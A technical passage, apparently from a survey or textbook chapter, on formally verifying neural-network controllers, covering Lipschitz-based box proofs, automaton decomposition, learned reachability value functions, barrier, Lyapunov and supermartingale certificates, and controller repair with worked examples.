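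The computing time is also hard to predict. In another test, a linear plant with two state variables had to enter a series of shrinking regions and stay in each for a given time, up to step 60. Hashemi and colleagues split the initial set into 25 equal squares and verified all of them, with a lowest robustness of 0.18. The fastest square took 6 seconds, the slowest took 53 minutes, and all 25 took about 4.3 hours in total.

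This method also applies to the example controller from earlier sections, since the plant is linear and the controller uses three ReLU units. It would give an exact minimum robustness of about −0.40, which occurs at the two resting points. It would therefore find violations that occupy only 4 billionths of the initial set and that robustness-guided search is likely to miss.

### Proving a box from its corners

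Exact star sets do not work for activation functions such as tanh. For these, Hashemi and colleagues combine simulations with the Lipschitz constant of the robustness, which is the largest change in robustness per unit of distance between two initial states.

Suppose the verifier has a box of initial states with diagonal d. It simulates a trajectory from each corner and finds the lowest robustness among them, ρ_min. It also computes an upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant within the box. If ρ_min is positive and

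d < ρ_min / L

then robustness is positive everywhere in the box. Every state in the box is at most d away from the corner with the lowest robustness, so its robustness is at least ρ_min − L·d, which is above zero. (The condition is stricter than necessary. No point in a box is more than half a diagonal from its nearest corner, so a box with twice the diagonal would also be safe.)

If a corner of the box has negative robustness, the verifier returns that corner as a counterexample. Otherwise, if the condition fails, it splits the box and repeats the check on each part.

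In one test, the plant and the controller are small tanh networks. The system must reach one region within steps 3 to 6, and a second region 9 to 13 steps later. The initial set is a square with side length 1.

| Round | Squares checked | Diagonal | Squares proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.35 | 8 |
| 3 | 32 | 0.18 | 32 |

The whole proof took 90 seconds.

The example controller shows how the Lipschitz bound prevents false proofs. The corners of its initial set, 0 and 1, have robustness 0.2 and 0.169. But inside the spike, robustness changes by at least about 1,000 per unit of x, so L must be at least 1,000. The condition then allows only boxes less than 0.0002 wide. The main violating strip is wider than that, so the verifier can't cover it without placing a corner inside it.

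The hard part is computing a small enough L. A simple bound multiplies the steepest slopes of all time steps. With the smaller spike of height 0.2, which the previous section proved safe, the steepest slope of a single step is 200.5, so the bound over five steps is 200.5⁵, or about 320 billion. The true Lipschitz constant of the robustness is only about 12.5, because a trajectory can pass through the spike only once, and its state then halves at each step.

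Hashemi and colleagues compute tighter bounds by convex optimisation, which is slow. For a quadrotor with a learned plant and 20 time steps, they divided the initial set into 64 cubes, most of which took about 40 minutes each. The theorem also applies to plants described by general nonlinear differential equations, but they report that the bounds for these were too loose to reach a conclusion, so the implementation worked only for linear and neural network plants.

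The method is sound. If the lowest robustness is positive and L stays bounded, small enough boxes always meet the condition. Without that positive margin, the splitting may never end, as with other methods that split the input.

### Dividing the task with an automaton

A long task can also be broken into short ones. In *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*, Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros (2022) start with several trained controllers, each of which steers a drone towards one region. Their program looks for an order in which to use the controllers so that the drone satisfies an LTL formula from every initial state. The formula must be co-safe, meaning that a finite trajectory is enough to satisfy it. It can therefore require the drone to avoid an obstacle until it reaches the goal, but it can't use "always" to require something forever.

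The program first translates the formula into an automaton, a diagram whose nodes record how much of the task is complete. For "visit region 2, but not before region 1", the automaton has a start node, a node for "region 1 visited" and a final node. Each move between nodes is a reach-avoid problem, and the program checks the moves as follows:

1. Start with the set of states in which the drone can be at the current node.
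2. Choose a controller that steers towards a region that would trigger the next move.
3. Compute over-approximations of the reachable sets under this controller.
4. Accept the move if some set lies entirely inside the target region and all earlier sets stay where the automaton remains at the current node.
5. Use the last set as the starting set for the next node, and continue until the final node. If a move fails, try another controller or another path.

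In one case study, a drone with six state variables and linear dynamics must visit two regions in either order while avoiding two obstacles. The program proved that the drone is inside region 2 after three steps and inside region 1 after three more. In another case study, a controller trained on only 100 data points never brought the whole set into its region, so the program switched to a better controller, which succeeded after six steps.

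A third case study required the drone to visit region 1 before region 2, but the controller for region 1 flew the drone through region 2 on the way. The program found no solution. One computed set lay entirely inside the forbidden region, so the violation was real under that controller and not a result of loose bounds.

Decomposition keeps each proof short, but it loses information wherever two pieces join. Step 4 requires all trajectories to be in the target region at the same time. The robot at the start of this section would fail this check, even though all its trajectories reach the goal. The proof also covers only a fixed schedule. In the first case study, the drone has to switch controllers after exactly three steps, because the program did not analyse earlier or later switches.

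The program also discards the relation between the final states of one piece and the initial states that led to them. Suppose all trajectories end the first piece on the line between (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the program encloses this line in a box, the next piece also has to succeed from (0, 1), which no trajectory reaches. A failure from that corner alone prevents the proof.

The search is also incomplete, so a failed search does not prove that no suitable order exists. Wang and colleagues note that the program accepts the first controller that works for a move, even if another would leave the drone in a better set for the next move. It may also reject a move that would have worked if the drone had first flown somewhere else.

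*Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to plants with unknown equations and bounded disturbances, using only a simulator. At each step, the program simulates a sample of states, takes the convex hull of the results and enlarges it by a fixed padding. The enlarged set contains the true reachable set with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ depends on the number of samples, the padding and the number of state variables.

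The stated goal is a controller that satisfies the formula with probability 1, but the guarantee for a horizon of F steps holds with probability (1 − δ)^F, which is about 95% for δ = 0.001 and F = 50. This probability comes from the samples used in the analysis. Every trajectory satisfies the formula if all the computed sets contain the true ones, but the proof may be wrong if any of them does not. The 95% is therefore like a confidence level, and the guarantee is weaker than that of a sound verifier.

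### Learned value functions

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from a task to compute the set of states from which the task is possible. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) gives the standard definition for reach-avoid tasks, in which a state belongs to this set if some control brings the system to the target without entering the unsafe region, whatever the disturbance. A value function V describes the set. By the usual convention for these tasks, V is negative where the task is possible, so its sign is opposite to that of robustness.

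This calculation concerns the best possible control, whereas verification concerns a particular controller. If the controller is fixed, the same calculation without the choice of control gives the worst robustness from each initial state, which a verifier needs.

The standard numerical method computes V on a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate V.

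Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) apply this to STL in *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis*. They first have to handle formulas with several "eventually" goals. Suppose a robot at position 0 moves at no more than 1 metre per second and must visit both −2 and 2 within 3 seconds. It can reach either point in 2 seconds, so position 0 is in the feasible set for each goal. But visiting both takes at least 6 seconds, so the intersection of the two sets contains states from which the robot can't complete the full task.

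The program DeepSTLReach considers every order in which the system could visit the goals. For each order, it starts with the last goal and works backwards, so that the target for each earlier goal includes only states from which the remaining goals are still reachable. The feasible set is the union of the sets computed for each order. The number of orders grows quickly, from 24 for four goals to 720 for six. The method works only if the goals and their constraints can be separated in this way, so it does not cover all of STL.

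A conventional solver first computes V on a grid, and a network with four hidden layers of 128 units learns to reproduce these values. Its loss is the squared error plus a penalty for predicting values that are too low where the task is impossible. The penalty makes the network less likely to classify an infeasible state as feasible, but does not rule this out.

For a moving point with four state variables, the trained network took 0.038 seconds to evaluate the feasible set, compared with 39.5 seconds for the solver. The network's time excludes training and the solver runs that produced the training data. The network therefore speeds up repeated evaluation but does not remove the solver's limit on the number of state variables. The experiments also assume no disturbances.

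Choi and colleagues tested the result on 100 random initial states. Every state inside the learned set led to a successful trajectory, and the planner found no valid trajectory from any state outside it. A test of 100 runs without a failure supports an accuracy of at least 97%, but it does not prove that the learned set is correct for every initial state.

Other methods train the network without solutions from a grid. DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, uses the differential equation that V has to satisfy. Its loss measures how far the network is from satisfying this equation at sampled states and times. *ConDR* (2026) points out that this loss penalises errors in both directions equally, so the trained network can classify unsafe states as safe.

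*ConDR* proposes learning a subsolution instead. A subsolution satisfies the equation as an inequality, which keeps it on one side of the true value function. If that is the cautious side, every state it classifies as safe is safe. But this guarantee requires the inequality to hold at every state and time, which a low loss on samples can't establish, for the same reasons as with a temporal logic loss.

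In reinforcement learning, too, what is proved in theory does not fully carry over to the trained network. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) defines an update rule and proves that repeated exact updates converge to the correct reachability value function. A neural network only approximates these updates, and the evidence that its results agree with conventional solutions is from numerical experiments.

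Learned value functions are therefore not sound by themselves, but they can still help with a proof. An engineer can use one to choose a promising initial set and verify the actual controller on that set with one of the sound methods above. An error in the learned function may make the proof fail, but it can't cause the method to verify a controller that violates the specification from that set.

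## Proof certificates for unbounded time and random disturbances

Reachability analysis computes the set of reachable states one control period at a time, so an analysis of 50 periods proves nothing about period 51. A bounded analysis is enough for a formula with a deadline, but not for a requirement such as "the drone never hits the building", which has no end time.

The analysis can avoid this limit if a computed set falls inside an earlier one. In the hand proof with the spike of height 0.2, every state in [0, 1] moves to a state in [0, 0.5005]. That interval lies inside [0, 1], so the same calculation applies at every later step, and the state never exceeds 1.

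A certificate is a function of the state that extends this argument to unbounded time and random disturbances. Its conditions relate each state only to the next one, and induction extends the result to all later steps. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) distinguishes the certificate from the proof rule, a theorem of the form "if a function with these properties exists, the specification holds". Each closed loop needs a new certificate, but the rule only has to be proved once.

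### Barrier functions for safety

A barrier function B proves that the closed loop never enters an unsafe region. Writing x′ for the state that follows x, the conditions are:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0.

Every trajectory starts with B ≤ 0 by condition 1 and keeps B ≤ 0 by condition 3, so by condition 2 it never reaches an unsafe state.

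For the closed loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) with initial set [0, 1] and unsafe states x > 1.2, the function B(x) = x − 1.1 works. It is at most −0.1 on the initial set and above 0.1 on the unsafe states. If x ≤ 1.1, then 0.5x ≤ 0.55, so condition 3 holds too. This proves "always x ≤ 1.2" with no time limit.

Condition 3 has to hold for every state with B ≤ 0, including states that no trajectory visits. Suppose the closed loop is x(k+1) = −0.5x(k) instead. It is just as safe, but B(x) = x − 1.1 now fails, because B(−4) is negative and the next state is 2, where B is positive. The function |x| − 1.1 passes. The closed loop may therefore still be safe when a candidate fails the check.

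Control barrier functions weaken the third condition, requiring only that some available command keeps B ≤ 0. They prove that a safe controller exists but not that a given network is safe. However, a layer built into the controller can use them to choose safe commands.

### Lyapunov-like functions for reaching and staying

To prove that every trajectory reaches a target, an engineer needs a set that trajectories never leave and a function V on it with two properties:

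1. V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere in the set.
2. V(x′) ≤ V(x) − ε for every state outside the target, with a fixed ε > 0.

V decreases by at least ε with each step outside the target, and it cannot become negative. A trajectory that starts with V = v must therefore reach the target within v/ε steps.

The deadline this argument proves depends on V. For x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) on [0, 1] with target x ≤ 0.2, the function V(x) = x falls by more than 0.1 at each step outside the target, which proves arrival within 10 steps. A better choice is V(x) = 1 + log₂(5x) outside the target and 0 inside it. It falls by at least 1 per step and starts at no more than 3.33, so every trajectory arrives within 3 steps. Only the second function proves the original requirement to reach 0.2 by step 5.

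A Lyapunov function V proves that the state converges to an equilibrium, a state that the closed loop does not leave once it is there. V is continuous, zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and it decreases at every step from any other state. A trajectory that enters a set {V ≤ c} therefore never leaves it. If V stayed above some positive level, the trajectory would remain in a region away from the equilibrium. When that region is closed and bounded, V would fall by at least a fixed amount at every step and eventually become negative, which is impossible. V therefore tends to zero, and the state tends to the equilibrium.

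The set {V ≤ c} has to lie within the region where the engineer checked the decrease. Suppose the closed loop is x(k+1) = −0.9x(k) and the check covers the interval [−0.5, 1] with V(x) = x². V decreases everywhere in the interval, but a trajectory from 1 moves to −0.9, which is outside the interval. The check supports a claim only about {x² ≤ 0.25}, the states between −0.5 and 0.5. Such a set is an inner estimate of the region of attraction, which *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) defines as all initial states from which the system converges to the equilibrium.

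### The learn-and-check loop

Engineers used to construct certificates by hand, often from the physical energy of the system. A neural network can take over this work, with a procedure that computer scientists call counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. Train a network V on sampled states, with a loss that penalises violations of the certificate's conditions.
2. Ask a sound checker for any state in the whole region that violates a condition. The checker can be a branch-and-bound program or an SMT solver, which decides whether any numbers satisfy a given logical formula.
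3. If the checker proves that no such state exists, V is a certificate.
4. Otherwise, add the counterexample to the training data and return to step 1.

The example controller illustrates the loop if the factor in front of its spike is 290, which makes the spike 0.29 high and moves the state 0.601 to 0.5905. Suppose the designer wants V to fall by at least 0.1 per step outside the target x ≤ 0.2 and first tries V(x) = x. This candidate violates the condition only on a strip about 0.0006 wide, so there is a 54% chance that 1,000 uniform samples all miss the strip and the loss is zero.

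The checker returns x = 0.601, where V falls by only 0.0105. With this state in the data, training can produce

V(x) = x + 20·[r(x − 0.595) − r(x − 0.600)]

which adds 0.1 to V for every state above 0.600. States in the spike move to 0.5905 or less, so they lose this extra amount in one step. The new candidate falls by at least 0.1 from every state outside the target, and the checker accepts it. Since V is at most 1.1 on the initial set, every trajectory reaches the target within 11 steps.

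A zero training loss means only that a candidate certificate is ready for checking, and the loss may stay positive even for a valid certificate. The loss in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) has this property because it estimates averages over random noise from a few samples. The soundness of the result depends only on the checker, so a mistake in the loss can waste time but can't produce a false proof.

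The loop may never end, for several reasons:

- The claim may be false. The original example controller has a resting point near 0.6003, where x′ = x. No function can decrease there, so training the certificate alone can never succeed.
- The claim may be true but have no certificate of the chosen type, or none that a network of the chosen size can represent.
- A suitable network may exist without training finding it. Each update can repair one state and break the condition at another, and there are infinitely many states.
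- The checker may run out of time, or its bounds may be too loose to confirm a valid candidate.

Programs therefore stop at a time limit and return "unknown". Žikelić and colleagues pre-trained three controllers for only 20 iterations, froze them and searched for certificates. The search failed for all three after 7 to 10 rounds. When the program could also change the controller, the search succeeded for two of the three.

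A counterexample in this loop also differs from one in falsification, because the controller may still satisfy the specification from that state. At x = 0.601, for example, the controller with the factor 290 violates a condition on V, but its trajectory from there still reaches the target in three steps. The engineer has to simulate the trajectory to find out whether it violates the specification.

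Abate also describes work by Rickard and colleagues that replaces the sound checker with a statistical guarantee based on the training samples. This makes the method faster and removes the need for a complete model, but the result is probabilistic.

### Supermartingales for random disturbances

Many plants are subject to random disturbances such as wind or sensor noise. If the noise can be arbitrarily large, a violation is always possible, so the universal claim is false. An engineer can still try to prove that, from every initial state, the closed loop meets the specification with probability at least p over the noise.

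The proofs use supermartingales, which are sequences of random values, such as a gambler's wealth in a fair or unfavourable game, where the expected next value, given the past, is never higher than the current value. A gambler who starts such a game with 1 dollar and can't go into debt has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10 dollars. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 10 dollars would have an expected final wealth of more than 1 dollar.

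Žikelić and colleagues define a reach-avoid supermartingale for a target, an unsafe region and a probability p below 1. It is a continuous function V that meets four conditions:

1. V(x) ≥ 0 for every state.
2. V(x) ≤ 1 for every initial state.
3. V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) for every unsafe state.
4. The expected value of V(x′) is at most V(x) − ε at every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), with a fixed ε > 0.

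If such a function exists, then from every initial state, the closed loop has a probability of at least p of reaching the target without entering the unsafe region.

We can see why by stopping each run when it reaches the target or V reaches 1/(1 − p). Each step before that point lowers the expected value of V by at least ε. Since V starts at no more than 1 and can't become negative, the expected number of steps is at most 1/ε, so the run stops with probability 1. The expected value of V at the end is at most 1. If a share q of runs end with V at 1/(1 − p) or higher, they contribute at least q/(1 − p) to that expected value, so q is at most 1 − p. The other runs reach the target without first entering the unsafe region, because V is at least 1/(1 − p) there.

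With an empty target and ε = 0, the same conditions define a stochastic barrier function, which bounds the probability of ever becoming unsafe. But if Gaussian noise of constant strength pushes the state at every step, the state eventually leaves any bounded region, so no positive p can be guaranteed for unlimited time.

A reach-avoid certificate bounds the expected number of steps to the target but gives no other guarantee about meeting a deadline. To certify "within 10 seconds", an engineer can add a clock to the state and treat every state outside the target as unsafe once the clock passes 10 seconds. The extra state variable makes the check harder.

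### A worked probability bound

Suppose the state x halves with probability 0.9 at each step, and a gust of wind doubles it with probability 0.1. The initial set is [0, 1], the target is x ≤ 0.2 and the unsafe region is x ≥ 10. Two simple functions meet the four conditions.

| Certificate V(x) | Expected value after one step | Lowest value in the unsafe region | Certified probability |
|---|---|---|---|
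| x | 0.65x | 10 | 90% |
| x³ | 0.9125x³ | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The true probability can be calculated directly in this case, and its lowest value over the initial set is 99.985%. Both certificates are correct. A certified probability is a lower bound, so a low value can result from a loose certificate as well as from a poor controller.

For a neural network controller, condition 4 is the hardest to check because the expected value has no simple formula. The checker of Žikelić and colleagues divides the noise into small ranges, bounds V on each by interval propagation and weights the bounds by probability. It does this only at the points of a grid, and covers the states in between with Lipschitz constants. If L_f, L_π and L_V are the constants of the plant, the controller and the certificate, then moving x by a distance τ changes the two sides of the condition by at most τK in total, where

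K = L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1)

The checker therefore requires a decrease of more than τK at the grid points. Small Lipschitz constants allow a coarser grid, so the training loss also penalises large constants.

The controllers and certificates had two hidden layers of 128 units, and each search had a three-hour limit. The highest certified probabilities were 93.3% for a linear system with two state variables and limited commands, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for a collision avoidance task. A simpler method, which first proves that the target is reached and then considers safety, certified 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two tasks and failed on the third. These bounds hold for unlimited time, a guarantee that sampling and step-by-step analysis could not provide.

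*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) tightens the earlier theorem's bound on the failure probability from 1/λ to γᴺ/λ, where V is at least λ in the unsafe region and γᴺ is at most 1. With λ = 10 and γᴺ = 0.1, the certified probability of success rises from 90% to 99%. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the approach to continuous-time plants and to tasks that require the state to remain in the target after reaching it. Its examples include a pendulum with random disturbances and a neural controller.

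### Certificates for all omega-regular properties

Some tasks are more complex than reaching a target safely. For example, a patrol robot may have to keep returning to a charging station forever. This requirement is an omega-regular property, meaning that a finite automaton can decide whether an infinite trajectory satisfies it. Every LTL formula expresses an omega-regular property.

A standard result reduces each omega-regular property to a finite list of Streett pairs. A trajectory satisfies a pair of sets (A, B) if it visits A only finitely often or B infinitely often. For the patrol robot, A contains every state and B is the charging station. In general, the state also has to record the current node of the automaton.

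Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, introduced the first certificate for the whole class. For each pair it requires a function V ≥ 0, on a set that the system never leaves, with the following limits:

| Current state | Limit on the expected next value of V |
|---|---|
| in A but not in B | V(x) − ε |
| in B | V(x) + M |
| elsewhere | V(x) |

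V decreases by at least ε on average at each visit to A outside B, and it can increase on average only at visits to B, by at most M each. Since V is never negative, its expected decreases before visit m + 1 to B total at most V(x(0)) + mM. The expected number of visits to A outside B in that period is therefore finite, so the actual number is finite with probability 1. This holds for every m, so with probability 1, a trajectory that visits B only finitely often also visits A only finitely often.

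One example, similar to the halving loop used here, starts at x = 100 and follows x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k), with w uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. The state must enter the interval from −1 to 1 and stay there forever, without falling below −1 first. The certificate is V = x + 1 until the state enters the interval, and 0 afterwards. Before entry, V falls by at least 0.5 per step on average. To show that the state never leaves the interval after entering, the proof also needs a set that the system always stays in, defined by x ≥ −0.2 before entry and −0.2 ≤ x ≤ 0.9 afterwards.

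This certificate works only for properties that hold with probability 1. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction with two linked functions. The first shows that the system probably never enters a part of the automaton from which it can no longer succeed, and the second shows that the system keeps visiting the accepting nodes as long as it avoids that part.

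The first function starts at or below a negative number η and must be at least 0 wherever success is impossible. It falls by at least ε per step on average, and its change at each step lies within a range of length M. The system can fail only if the function rises to 0 or above despite this average decrease, which happens with probability at most exp(8ηε/M²).

In the main example, a random walk starts between 2 and 3 and moves by a uniform random amount between −2 and 1. It has to visit x ≤ 0 infinitely often, but it gets stuck forever if it passes 100. The function −9 + (5/16)x has η = −8, ε = 5/32 and M = 1, so the failure probability is at most exp(−10), or about 0.00005.

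The published tests show how far these methods have come.

| Method | Properties | Systems | Certificate | Certified probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Žikelić and colleagues | reach-avoid | three control tasks with neural controllers | neural network | 90.4% to 93.3% | limit of 3 hours |
| Abate and colleagues, 2024 | omega-regular | random walks, room temperature and similar | linear | 100% | 0.09 to 29 seconds |
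| Henzinger and colleagues | omega-regular | random walks in one dimension | linear | 99.99% | 0.35 to 172 seconds |

The two methods for omega-regular properties do not yet handle neural networks. They describe the plant, the controller and the certificate by polynomial formulas with unknown coefficients, which a solver finds. This avoids the uncertain training phase, but neural controllers do not fit the form that the solver needs.

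A true property can lack a certificate of the required type. Suppose a gambler wins or loses 1 dollar with equal probability at each step. The gambler eventually goes into debt with probability 1, but the expected time until then is infinite. A function that falls by ε per step on average would imply a finite expected time, so no such function exists.

*Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) gives the first rules without this gap. If an omega-regular property holds with probability 1, a certificate exists. If it holds with a lower probability, the certified bound can come as close to that probability as desired. However, the proof covers only systems with countably many states, such as a gambler's wealth in whole dollars, and most plants have real-valued states.

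### Verified Lyapunov and barrier functions in 2025 and 2026

For systems without random noise, the certificates are often neural networks, and recent work focuses on checking them faster. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) still relies on an SMT solver. Its Lyapunov function adds a neural network to a quadratic term, and the training loss prevents either of the two Lyapunov conditions from dominating.

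*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a complete proof for a controller that holds an iron ball at a fixed height in a magnetic field, a system with three state variables. The SMT solver dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions over the chosen region. Close to the equilibrium, the Lyapunov function V and its decrease both approach zero, which makes a numerical check unreliable, so the proof uses the linearised closed loop there. All its eigenvalues have real parts of −7.48 or less, which establishes stability near the equilibrium. A numerical calculation suggests the ball also returns from states outside the proved region.

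SMT solvers slow down quickly as networks grow. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) replaces them with the linear bounds that network verifiers use. The barrier condition is still difficult to bound because it multiplies the network's gradient by the plant's dynamics, so the method also puts linear bounds on this product. In the paper's experiments, the method outperformed SMT-based tools and handled much larger networks.

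*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses branch-and-bound with Taylor expansions. On each box, the program computes the value and slope of the condition at one point and bounds the error using the second derivative. Halving a box's width divides this error by four, instead of by two for a bound without the slope, so the program needs far fewer boxes. It confirms the condition only to within a tolerance δ and outside a small excluded set. A designer who needs a strict proof should train the function to satisfy the condition by a margin larger than δ and treat the excluded set separately.

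The safety-certificate and drone-stability benchmarks in the 2026 competition for network verifiers, which α,β-CROWN solved completely, are also small, with at most six inputs.

### The objection about small systems and simple tasks

Nearly all of these systems have six state variables or fewer. With a certificate, a longer time horizon doesn't require more computation, but the checker still has to cover a whole region of the state space, so the computation needed for splitting still grows exponentially. The tasks are also simple, and most of the neural certificates cover only stability, safety or reaching a target. Researchers in the field largely accept these limitations, and Abate writes of an "acute need for scalable solutions".

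One approach is to use faster checkers. Checkers based on linear bounds and Taylor expansions can handle larger certificate networks, and they adapt the boxes to the problem instead of using a fixed grid. But plants with more state variables still take much more computation to verify.

Another reply concerns how to find the certificate. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, observe that current methods based on constrained optimisation scale poorly. They prove that reinforcement learning can supply a certificate as a by-product. Its value function gives the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. For a Streett pair, the reward is 1 in B, and also in any state from which the system will never visit A or B again. If the controller satisfies the pair with probability 1 and collects its next reward soon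 enough on average, then

W(x) = 1/(1 − γ) − value(x)

is a valid certificate. Reinforcement learning already handles large systems, so this is a promising route. However, the experiments use small grid worlds in which a program can calculate the value function exactly. A trained network only approximates it, so a sound checker would still have to examine the result, and the cost of checking would remain.

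Combining certified steps, as in the automaton method of the previous section, addresses the objection about simple tasks. If three linked reach-avoid steps each have a certified success probability of at least 99%, the whole task succeeds with probability at least 97%. This allows longer tasks but doesn't reduce the number of state variables.

For now, the objection holds for dimension and has lost some of its force for network size and task complexity.

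### Certified probabilities and measured rates

A certified probability of 95% and a measured satisfaction rate of 95% support different claims.

| | Certified probability | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | a proof from a model of the plant and the noise | a count of satisfying runs |
| Initial states | every state in the initial set | states drawn from a distribution |
| Time | can be unlimited | the horizon of the test |
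| Confidence level | none needed | needed, because of sampling error |
| Main weakness | the model may be wrong | test conditions may differ from use |

Testing the original example controller from uniformly sampled initial states would give a satisfaction rate near 99.98%. But a certificate has to cover every initial state, including 0.601, which violates the specification, so it can't prove a positive satisfaction probability for the whole initial set.

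The certified bound can also be lower than the simulated rate without contradicting it. In the gust example, a long simulation would give a rate near 99.985%, while the certificate V(x) = x proves only a lower bound of 90%.

A certified probability can be too high if the noise model is wrong. Suppose gusts occur with probability 0.2 instead of the assumed 0.1. The probability of success from the worst initial states then falls to 99.6%, below the 99.9% that V(x) = x³ certified. That certificate is valid only for gust probabilities up to 0.11, and at 0.2, x³ grows by 70% per step on average. The weaker certificate V(x) = x is valid for any gust probability below one third, so its 90% guarantee still holds.

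An engineer can test the noise model directly on the real plant. If 1,000 recorded steps contain about 200 gusts instead of the expected 100, the model is clearly wrong. Finding the same error by counting failures would take many more steps, because only about one run in 260 fails even at the higher gust rate.

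## Training for verifiability, repair and runtime fallback

An attempted proof can end in three ways, and each calls for a different next step.

| Answer | Next step |
|---|---|
| falsified | Confirm the violation, change the controller and verify the whole initial set again. |
| unknown | Try tighter bounds or a smaller initial set, or train a controller that is easier to verify. |
| verified | Freeze the weights. The proof applies only to this network, so any further training requires a new proof. |

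A designer can also add a fallback that takes over from the network at runtime. In some designs the fallback makes a proof possible even if nobody can verify the network.

### Retraining on a counterexample

The obvious way to repair a falsified controller is to add the violating initial state to the training data and continue training. The verifier then has to check the whole initial set again, as the example controller shows.

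Suppose a search returns x = 0.601, from which the spike pushes the state to 1.3005, above the limit of 1.2. The designer retrains with γ = 0.1, and the factor in front of the spike falls from 1000 to 790. The state 0.601 now moves to 1.0905, its loss is zero, and no trajectory exceeds 1.2. But the spike still contains two resting points, one near 0.6004, from which the state never falls to 0.2. The violating initial states have a total width of about 5 billionths, so new random samples would almost certainly miss them, though an exact verifier would find them. If retraining on a resting point then lowered the factor to 200, the earlier proof by hand would apply.

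Retraining a real network can also cause new violations, because most weights affect the commands for many different states.

### Repairing part of the controller

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that changes only the parts of a controller that prevent the proof. The controller must divide the state space into finitely many boxes, called cells, and give one fixed command in each. The paper uses networks built from small lookup tables, which have this form and can still be trained with gradients.

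A collision can become unavoidable many steps before it happens. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 10 metres per second and can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If it is 8 metres away, it has not yet crashed, but no command can prevent the collision. The states from which a collision is unavoidable form the losing set. A repair that only blocks commands causing a collision at the next step would act too late.

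ReachECO therefore looks several steps back:

1. Compute reachable sets forward until the next step from some box might enter the unsafe region or a part of the losing set found so far.
2. Search for other commands that give this box a safe continuation.
3. If there are none, go back one step and look for a safe continuation that is one step longer. Add any states that are certain to fail to the losing set.
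4. Choose one command for each cell so that all the required continuations work together. A constraint solver does this and tries to stay close to the original controller.
5. Resume the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The procedure always ends with either a verified controller or "unknown". If it tries every command and the solver does not time out, it finds a repair whenever the same cells, commands and bounds allow one.

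Kresse and colleagues compared ReachECO with retraining on a cruise control task, using five trained controllers of each type. The designer supplies the losing set in the first three rows of the table and only the unsafe region in the last two.

| Repair | Time (s) | Behaviour changed | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | 2 | 8% | yes |
| Retraining, lookup-table controllers | 25 | 97% | yes |
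| Retraining, ReLU controllers | 1,760 | 48% | yes |
| ReachECO, trying only full braking | 19 | 13% | yes |
| Retraining with temporal logic rewards, ReLU controllers | 47 | 41% | no |

The retraining data for the second and third rows included safe examples from the original controller to limit unwanted changes, but much of the behaviour still changed. The controllers in the last row still had violations in simulation after 200,000 further training steps. In this task, ReachECO's repair also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

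In another test, a controller for a model car had no violations in 1,000 simulated runs, but the attempted proof failed at the third step. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, and the proof then succeeded. Some of the changed cells were in regions that the simulated runs almost never reached. Kresse and colleagues do not know whether these cells contained rare violations or whether the bounds were too loose.

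ReachECO also verified three lookup-table controllers for a docking task from the closed-loop competition, whose own docking network remains unverified. It changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total, in the controller with the most unsafe behaviour in simulation.

The method handles safety and reach-avoid tasks, not full STL, and the search takes a lot of computation when it extends many steps ahead. On a smaller version of the cruise control task, the search took 163 seconds without any information about the losing set and 3 seconds with the exact set.

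When a certificate fails but the trajectories are safe, the certificate may need repair rather than the controller. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) takes this approach.

### After an "unknown" answer

Tighter bounds or another tool may settle the question without changing the claim. A smaller initial set is also worth trying, but it weakens the claim.

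In the competition's docking benchmark, JuliaReach found a proof in 7 seconds after its developers halved the range of both initial velocities. At the corner of the initial set closest to the speed limit, this raises the initial margin from 0.007 to about 0.2. The proof covers a quarter of the original initial set by volume. For the pole on a cart, CORA's proof covers 40% of the range of each of the four coordinates, which is 2.6% of the volume. A designer who shrinks the initial set must ensure that the real system starts inside it.

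If neither option is enough, the designer can train a new controller that is easier to verify.

### Set-based training

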